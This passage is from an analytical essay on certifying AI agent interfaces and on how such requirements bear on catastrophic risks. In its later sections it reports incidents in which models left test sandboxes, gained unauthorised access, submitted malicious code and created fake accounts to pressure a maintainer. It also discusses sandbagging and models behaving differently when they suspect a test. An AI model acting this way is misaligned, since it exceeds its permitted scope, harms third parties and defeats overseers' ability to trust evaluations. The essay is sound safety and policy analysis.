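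An employer may read only the first line of a certificate, so the tests must cover every part of the system that could make that line false. They can reasonably leave out the model if the claim holds whatever the model does. The tester can check this by replacing the model with a program that tries to reach the database without going through the logger. Assumptions need the same scrutiny. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers couldn't connect a malicious device to the local network. A scheme for agents shouldn't let a maker assume that the agent always uses the logger, because the employer wants to know whether it does.

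Testing more parts costs more, and reviewing source code costs more still, but a review can find flaws that don't show up in any output. If the authorization server created its tokens with a predictable generator, for example, they would look random to a tester. A reviewer can trace each secret value back to the code that produces it, which would also catch a maker whose documents are wrong, as Fortinet's were. Makers who don't want to hand over their code can let the reviewer read it at the maker's premises, although publishing the design would let many more people look for mistakes. Janovsky and colleagues also want laboratories to describe their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

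### Updates and new versions

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product, so a maker who fixes a flaw may lose the certificate. The standard lets makers submit only the changes for evaluation, but Kaluvuri and colleagues found that just 22% of certified products used this option. Among databases at one common assurance level, 25% of those that used it had a known vulnerability, compared with 85% of those that didn't. The comparison covered few databases, and the makers who used the option may already have been more careful.

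Re-evaluation can also be slow. Janovsky and colleagues found an update, released three years after certification, that fixed three flaws that had been public before the certificate was issued. Cryptographic flaws can last much longer. A second weakness in Infineon's software, called EUCLEAK, went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level evaluations. Some products certified by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security then needed new software and a new certificate, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*.

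The maker of the hiring agent may release a new version every week. Tests of the log and the tokens can run automatically each time, and a person needs to review the code only when the logger or the server changes. A new language model needs no review, because the tester has already tried a hostile one. The scheme should let the maker release an urgent security fix at once and allow, say, 30 days for the review, so that the maker never has to delay a fix to keep the certificate.

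MCP's rules change as well, so a certificate that never expired could outlast the rules it was based on. NIST introduced a five-year limit for FIPS 140-2 certificates in 2016 to remove old ones from its list. A one-year limit suits the hiring agent better. The scheme must also be able to revoke certificates early if someone finds a fault in the standard itself, as happened with the random-number generator.

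### Withdrawing certificates and reporting failures

If a researcher finds that a software library used by many MCP servers accepts expired tokens, the scheme has to find every certified product that contains the library. Common Criteria makes this hard because the information is scattered through documents written for people. For the Infineon flaw, Janovsky and colleagues' program linked 16 certificates directly to the database entry and found another 119 that referred to them, though some of those 119 may cover products that did not contain the faulty software. A list of components in a standard format would give a quicker and more reliable answer.

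Suspension is often better than immediate withdrawal, because it warns customers and gives the maker time to fix the product. The employer's software could check the certificate's status every day and stop the agent from changing applications during a suspension. The scheme should also be able to suspend a certificate when the claim is false, even if the tested parts conform to the standard. Otherwise, in a case like the USB drives, an insecure product would keep a valid certificate.

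The scheme should then publish which versions failed, which requirement they broke, why the test missed it and what the new test is. Common Criteria keeps much of this confidential. Some of its updates say only that a flaw doesn't affect the certified part, with the reasons kept in an unpublished report. Janovsky and colleagues recommend publishing these reports, along with the reason whenever a certificate ends early.

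Publishing too soon can help attackers. Nemec and colleagues gave Infineon eight months before disclosing the flaw, and at first released only a summary and a tool for finding weak keys. Bernstein and Lange worked out the main ideas of the attack from these within a day, and within a week had attack software that ran faster than the discoverers'. Holding back the details therefore gains little time once the flaw is public. The scheme should use the private period to warn every affected customer, a step that failed in Estonia's case.

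### Making someone pay for a failure

Certification costs makers money, while the losses from a bad product often fall on someone else. The card networks changed this by making whichever side had not adopted chips, the card issuer or the merchant, pay for counterfeit fraud. NIST told Cohney and colleagues in 2018 that an effort was under way to make vendors fully responsible for the security of their validated products.

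The hiring agent's maker could promise to pay the employer a fixed sum for every change that appears in the database's records but not in the agent's log. The employer could prove the failure by comparing the two. If the laboratory skipped a test listed on the certificate, it could owe part of the sum. A small maker might need insurance to make such a promise, which would raise its prices or keep it out of the scheme. But the insurer would have a reason to examine the product and the laboratory closely before setting a premium.

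Responsibility is harder to assign for an authorization flow. If an attacker gets into the database with an expired token, the server's maker should pay, because the certificate states that the server refuses such tokens. But if a recruiter approves a malicious program on the consent page, the maker may blame the recruiter, who may blame the page. The scheme can settle part of this in advance by specifying what the page must show. The maker would then pay if the page left out the program's name or the address that receives the authorization code.

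## Judging what interface requirements do for catastrophic AI risks

A maker can compensate an employer for a missing log entry, but nobody can pay for a pandemic. An interface requirement therefore reduces catastrophic risk mainly by stopping the harm beforehand. To judge whether it does, write out the steps by which the catastrophe would happen and ask three questions about each:

1. Which interface check, if any, stands in the way?
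2. Whom does the check bind?
3. Can someone avoid it by taking another route?

A check can stop only the attackers who encounter it. If it stops 90% of them, but half of all attackers take a route without the check, it stops 45% of attackers overall. That share falls as attackers learn which route to avoid.

The benefit also depends on how many organisations an attacker needs. If 80% of organisations apply a check properly, an attacker who needs only one can use one of the other 20%, so the check may achieve nothing. An attacker who needs all of them at once loses 80% of the targets.

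### An AI-assisted biological attack

In outline, someone plans the attack with an AI model's help, obtains genetic material, produces the pathogen and releases it.

| Step | Interface check | Whom it binds | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Vetted access to models with fewer biology safeguards | One developer's customers | Another developer's model |
| Obtaining genetic material | Screening of DNA orders and customers | Suppliers that screen | A supplier that doesn't |
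| Production and release | None at an AI system's boundary | Nobody | Not needed |

Anthropic's newest model shows how vetted access works. The model is available as two products, Fable and Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes those requests to an older model (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

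A tester can check in seconds that an unapproved account can't reach Mythos. The claim that Fable recognises every dangerous biology question is about behaviour, and safeguards of this kind have a mixed record. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in its first trends report that every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way. But according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

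Help with planning is getting more useful. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card on a trial in which teams had 16 hours to complete a research task with Mythos 5.2. One of the tasks concerned viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

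Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what score would have counted as reaching it. Even careful measurement can't produce a pass or fail verdict unless the cutoff score is fixed in advance.

### A large cyberattack

A cyberattack crosses interfaces at almost every step, as the attacker gets access to a capable model, breaks into a network, moves between machines, takes control of equipment and repeats the process elsewhere. AI models can already do much of this in simulations. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a version of Mythos solved AISI's simulation of an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. AISI was already building harder simulations with active defences.

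Vetting who can use a model restricts only that developer's customers. The potential targets of an attack can apply stronger checks. For example, a water company can require a valid token for every request between its machines, give each account narrow permissions and set its pumps to reject unsigned commands. A tester can verify all three measures, and they work the same way whichever model the attacker uses.

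Suppose 950 of a country's 1,000 water companies implement interface requirements well. A criminal who wants a ransom from any one company can still choose among the other 50, but an attacker who wants to cut off the whole country's water can reach only those 50. In this case, the requirements do more to prevent a nationwide cutoff than to prevent ordinary ransom attacks.

This estimate is wrong if the 950 companies share a faulty component. The flaw in Infineon's chips, for example, affected passports, laptops and identity cards at the same time. An attacker is also more likely to look for a programming error than to send an expired token, so passing the conformance tests is only part of the defence.

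### An AI system acting against its operators

Here, the model itself acts outside its task, reaches computers that its operator doesn't control, keeps running after the operator objects, and does large-scale damage. The operator can put a check at each of the first three steps, but the potential victims need their own checks at the last, such as the water companies' signed commands.

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 tested the early steps. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the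 model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

A rule that the agent may contact only the simulated network would have blocked those actions, regardless of the model's reasons. A tester could have found the open route by trying to load any public website. AISI has since improved its sandboxing and monitoring and now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

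Another incident that month shows a limit of such tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had used a previously unknown vulnerability. A conformance test covers only the routes its author has thought of, so the environment would probably have passed one.

A model could cause some harms without breaking any interface requirement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model would deliberately do poor work across many tasks. A safety researcher who relied on that work might reach wrong conclusions, even though the model had permission to write every file it wrote.

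### Three positions

Some of the people who write and explain interface standards make only modest claims for them. C2PA is meant to provide evidence of tampering, not proof of truth, and Dissanayaka sets similar limits on what OAuth can establish. The best argument for this view is that an interface check compares a message with a rule, and a harmful request can satisfy every rule. On this view, interface requirements help people establish what happened and who is responsible, but do little else.

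The argument holds for content credentials, labels and most logs. A label on a picture doesn't block any step in the three scenarios. But the argument doesn't hold for every interface requirement. A DNA supplier that refuses an order stops an attack at that supplier, and a blocked internet route stops an agent.

Others see interface requirements as groundwork for stronger safeguards. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues define "agent infrastructure" as shared systems and protocols outside the agents that shape how they interact with the world. They list three functions: tracing actions to particular agents or people, shaping interactions, and detecting and undoing harm. They compare it with HTTPS, the protocol that protects connections to websites and that online commerce came to depend on. Earlier, in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed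 identifiers for individual running copies of an AI system. People could attach information to these identifiers, such as past incidents.

The case for identifiers is that many other measures need them. An operator can't suspend one misbehaving agent among thousands without knowing which one it is, and an incident report is of little use to others if they can't recognise the system it describes. But an attacker's agent can do without an identifier unless other services turn away agents that lack one. If only 10% of agents have identifiers, a bank that requires them loses 90% of its agent traffic. The argument therefore depends on wide adoption and on someone building the measures that need identifiers.

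A third group doubts that such small measures are worth much. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI safe, and call for a worldwide halt to its development. Anyone who accepts this has reason to see a certificate for logs and tokens as false assurance that could help a company justify releasing a dangerous system. Buyers do read more into certificates than they cover, as they did with the encrypted USB drives with FIPS certificates. A labelling law can also take legislators' limited time away from a harder problem.

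It is uncertain how much effort interface requirements divert from AI alignment, because an engineer who writes tests for expired tokens might not have worked on alignment otherwise. Yudkowsky and Soares also want governments to monitor large clusters of AI chips, which would require records and checks that inspectors can test. Much of the disagreement is therefore about particular requirements. A requirement reduces catastrophic risk most when an attacker needs something that only a few organisations can supply, and those organisations will refuse to supply it.

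### Four requirements that might stop or limit a catastrophe

Each of the strongest candidates has a part that testers can decide pass or fail:

| Requirement | What a tester can do | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Place an authorised test order for a listed sequence and see whether the supplier stops it | Dangerous sequences that nobody has listed |
| External stop command | Send the signal while the system is busy and time how long everything takes to stop | Whether anyone will notice the danger in time |
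| Chip location check | Request a signed reply from a chip in a known place, then from one too far away | What the chip is computing |
| Incident report | Stage an incident and check the report's fields and date | Incidents that the company never finds |

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Many laboratories order DNA online from companies that build it to a given sequence, and some make their own with benchtop machines. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with known sequences of concern and check who the customer is. These checks apply whichever AI model helped plan an attack, including one that the attacker has downloaded.

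Published tests have found serious gaps. *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2024) reports that 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the screening software, done only on computers. The software missed many AI-redesigned versions of toxins and other dangerous proteins. After developers updated the software, it caught on average 97% of the designs most likely to still work.

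Checking a DNA order against a list of harmful sequences is a typical interface check. For a new sequence, the screening software has to predict whether it would do the same harm as a listed one, so testers can only measure how often the software succeeds. A screening standard therefore needs a pass-or-fail test on listed sequences and a required detection rate on new ones, with the test set kept secret.

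The United States adopted a binding policy on 5 November 2026. Researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, which must verify customers and screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should arrive in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, quotes several biosecurity experts who welcome the policy but see limits:

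- It binds only researchers with federal funding, and only in the United States.
- It covers sequences of 50 base pairs (DNA "letters") or more, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries about customers who divide an order among suppliers.
- It covers new benchtop machines, but only encourages makers to buy back or replace those already in use.
- NIST has to enforce it without enough assured funding.

The policy covers federal grantees, and an attacker is unlikely to be one, so its effect on attackers depends on whether suppliers that screen orders from federally funded customers also screen orders from everyone else, as Esvelt hopes. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should close this gap and that the text to do so already exists. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects access to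 the American market to give foreign suppliers a reason to screen too, and describes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand.

### What 80% coverage is worth

If 80% of suppliers screen their orders, a customer who picks a supplier at random is screened 80% of the time, but one who seeks out a supplier that doesn't screen is never screened. High coverage is therefore reassuring about careless customers but is almost no evidence that determined ones will be screened.

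Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, has set goals for 2030 that address both kinds of customer. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants to prevent malicious customers from easily telling which suppliers might let an order through.

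Suppose 80 of 100 suppliers screen, and 72 of those 80 would recognise a particular dangerous order. The table shows how often the attacker ends up with nothing:

| What the attacker does | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Picks one supplier at random | 72% |
| Knows which suppliers don't screen | 0% |
| Can't tell them apart, and tries up to five | 19% |
| The same, but the first refusal leads to an investigation that stops the attacker | 72% |

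Without shared reports, the system has only a 19% chance of stopping someone who makes five attempts. Raising the number of screening suppliers from 80 to 90 would increase that chance to only 34%, while making sure that every refusal reaches an investigator would increase it to 72%. A tester can check this too, by placing an order that the supplier should refuse and seeing whether the report arrives. The drawback is that some honest customers will have to explain a false alarm.

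All these figures apply only to attackers who need synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without building it from scratch. If half of capable attackers used one of them, the best figure in the table would fall from 72% to 36%.

Keeping attackers uncertain also conflicts with ordinary certification. A public list of certified products helps people buying hiring software. A public list of DNA suppliers that screen helps honest laboratories, but it also helps attackers guess which suppliers don't. The conflict disappears if the law requires every supplier to screen, because no supplier can then lawfully skip screening.

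### A stop command from outside

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure, but it sets no time limit for the halt. The article takes effect only with the postponed rules for high-risk systems, and a powerful general-purpose model does not automatically count as one. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it.

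A requirement that a model stop on command is testable once it specifies the signal, the deadline and what must stop, and a program outside the model carries out the stop. If the model runs on a company's own servers, that program can cut off power, network connections or access to the model's files.

Stopping the system is usually the shortest part of the response. Suppose an alert takes 40 minutes to reach someone on the night shift, that person takes 20 minutes to get approval, and the system stops two seconds after the command. Giving the night shift authority to act would save 20 minutes, while halving the stop time would save one second. A useful test is therefore an unannounced drill that starts with the first warning sign and ends when the last job has stopped.

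The 40 minutes depend on monitoring, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A stop command is most useful against a system that misbehaves on its operator's own machines. It can't reach a copy of the model on someone else's computer, so it is useless against an attacker who runs a downloaded model.

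Shutting down a widely used model can do harm, for example if a hospital depends on it. An operator who expects such harm may hesitate to give the command. Customers that provide essential services could be required to show in the same drill that they can work without the model for a day.

### Checking where chips are and what they do

Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. A government that wants to limit who trains such models can therefore start with the chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes a method for checking where a chip is, based on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a key stored inside, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

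Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may come from a distant chip or from a busy network.

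The evidence is reliable only if the key is protected. Someone who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer in Singapore, which would answer for the chip while the chip worked elsewhere. C2PA's credentials have the same weakness, and Buchanan's attack on the Pixel phone shows that protecting the key is not always enough. Inspectors could visit a random sample of the chips to confirm the results.

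The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, was reported in December 2025 to have built location software that customers could choose to install. Optional software helps honest data centres find stolen equipment, but smugglers can choose not to install it.

Checking what a chip computes is harder. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would later get the training records from the owner, repeat a small part of the computation, and compare the results. They would also need to know about every large group of chips, because an unregistered one would produce no records to check.

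Chip checks enforce a limit that someone has already set. Without a rule on who may train which models, they show only where the hardware is. They also come too late for models that already exist, which need far less equipment to run than to train.

### Incident reports

An incident report can prevent later incidents, though not the one it describes. OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review at Anthropic, which published the results nine days later, on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In three cases, a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Anthropic urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews.

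Those companies chose to publish. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Incidents like those of July, in which nobody was hurt, would fall outside that clause even though they were useful warnings.

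The deadline also starts when the company discovers the incident, and Anthropic found its three cases only when it reviewed old records. If an incident happens on 1 January and the company first reads the logs on 31 March, a report on 15 April would meet a 15-day deadline even though it comes three and a half months after the incident. A better requirement would also set a deadline for reading the logs, such as seven days after each test.

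Aviation investigators can compare accidents because the reports follow a common form. In 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, including the system involved, the harm and its severity. For catastrophic risks, reports should also include near misses, the permissions the system held and the check that finally stopped it. Publishing every detail could help attackers, so some fields should go only to a regulator and to other developers whose systems may have the same weakness.

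### What behavioural tests add

None of these requirements measures what a model will try to do with its permissions. Developers use behavioural tests for that. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed sets of test tasks, monitoring during training and use, and audits designed to provoke bad behaviour.

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. Pogorelec reports that in tests with deliberately weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, the model in the AISI incident. This is a large improvement over Mythos 5, but the difference from Opus 5.5 is probably not meaningful.

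*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a sandbox escape test that Anthropic now runs before it releases a model. The agent gets a routine task, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of these cases, but misuse what they find far less often than earlier models did. Because the scenarios are designed to tempt the model, these rates don't predict how often models do this in ordinary work.

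Simple measures cut how often a model reaches outside its sandbox by up to 96%. They include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a way to report weaknesses, and using auto mode's automated check. At best, a rate of one in three would fall to about one in 75. This helps a great deal in daily use, but an operator still needs a sandbox that contains the model in the remaining cases.

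The main difficulty is that models often suspect they are being tested. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which counts only cases where the suspicion seems to have influenced what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by this measure, the figure was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

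Suppose a model behaves well in 300 independent runs. By the 3/*n* formula, this supports a failure rate below 1%. If the model considered in 288 of those runs that it might be in a test, only 12 show how it behaves when it doesn't consider this, and 12 clean runs support only a failure rate below about 22%. This is the most pessimistic reading, because a model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would. Cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

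A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might do something harmful because it assumes that nobody real will suffer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's incident in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The paper recommends treating harmful actions in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.
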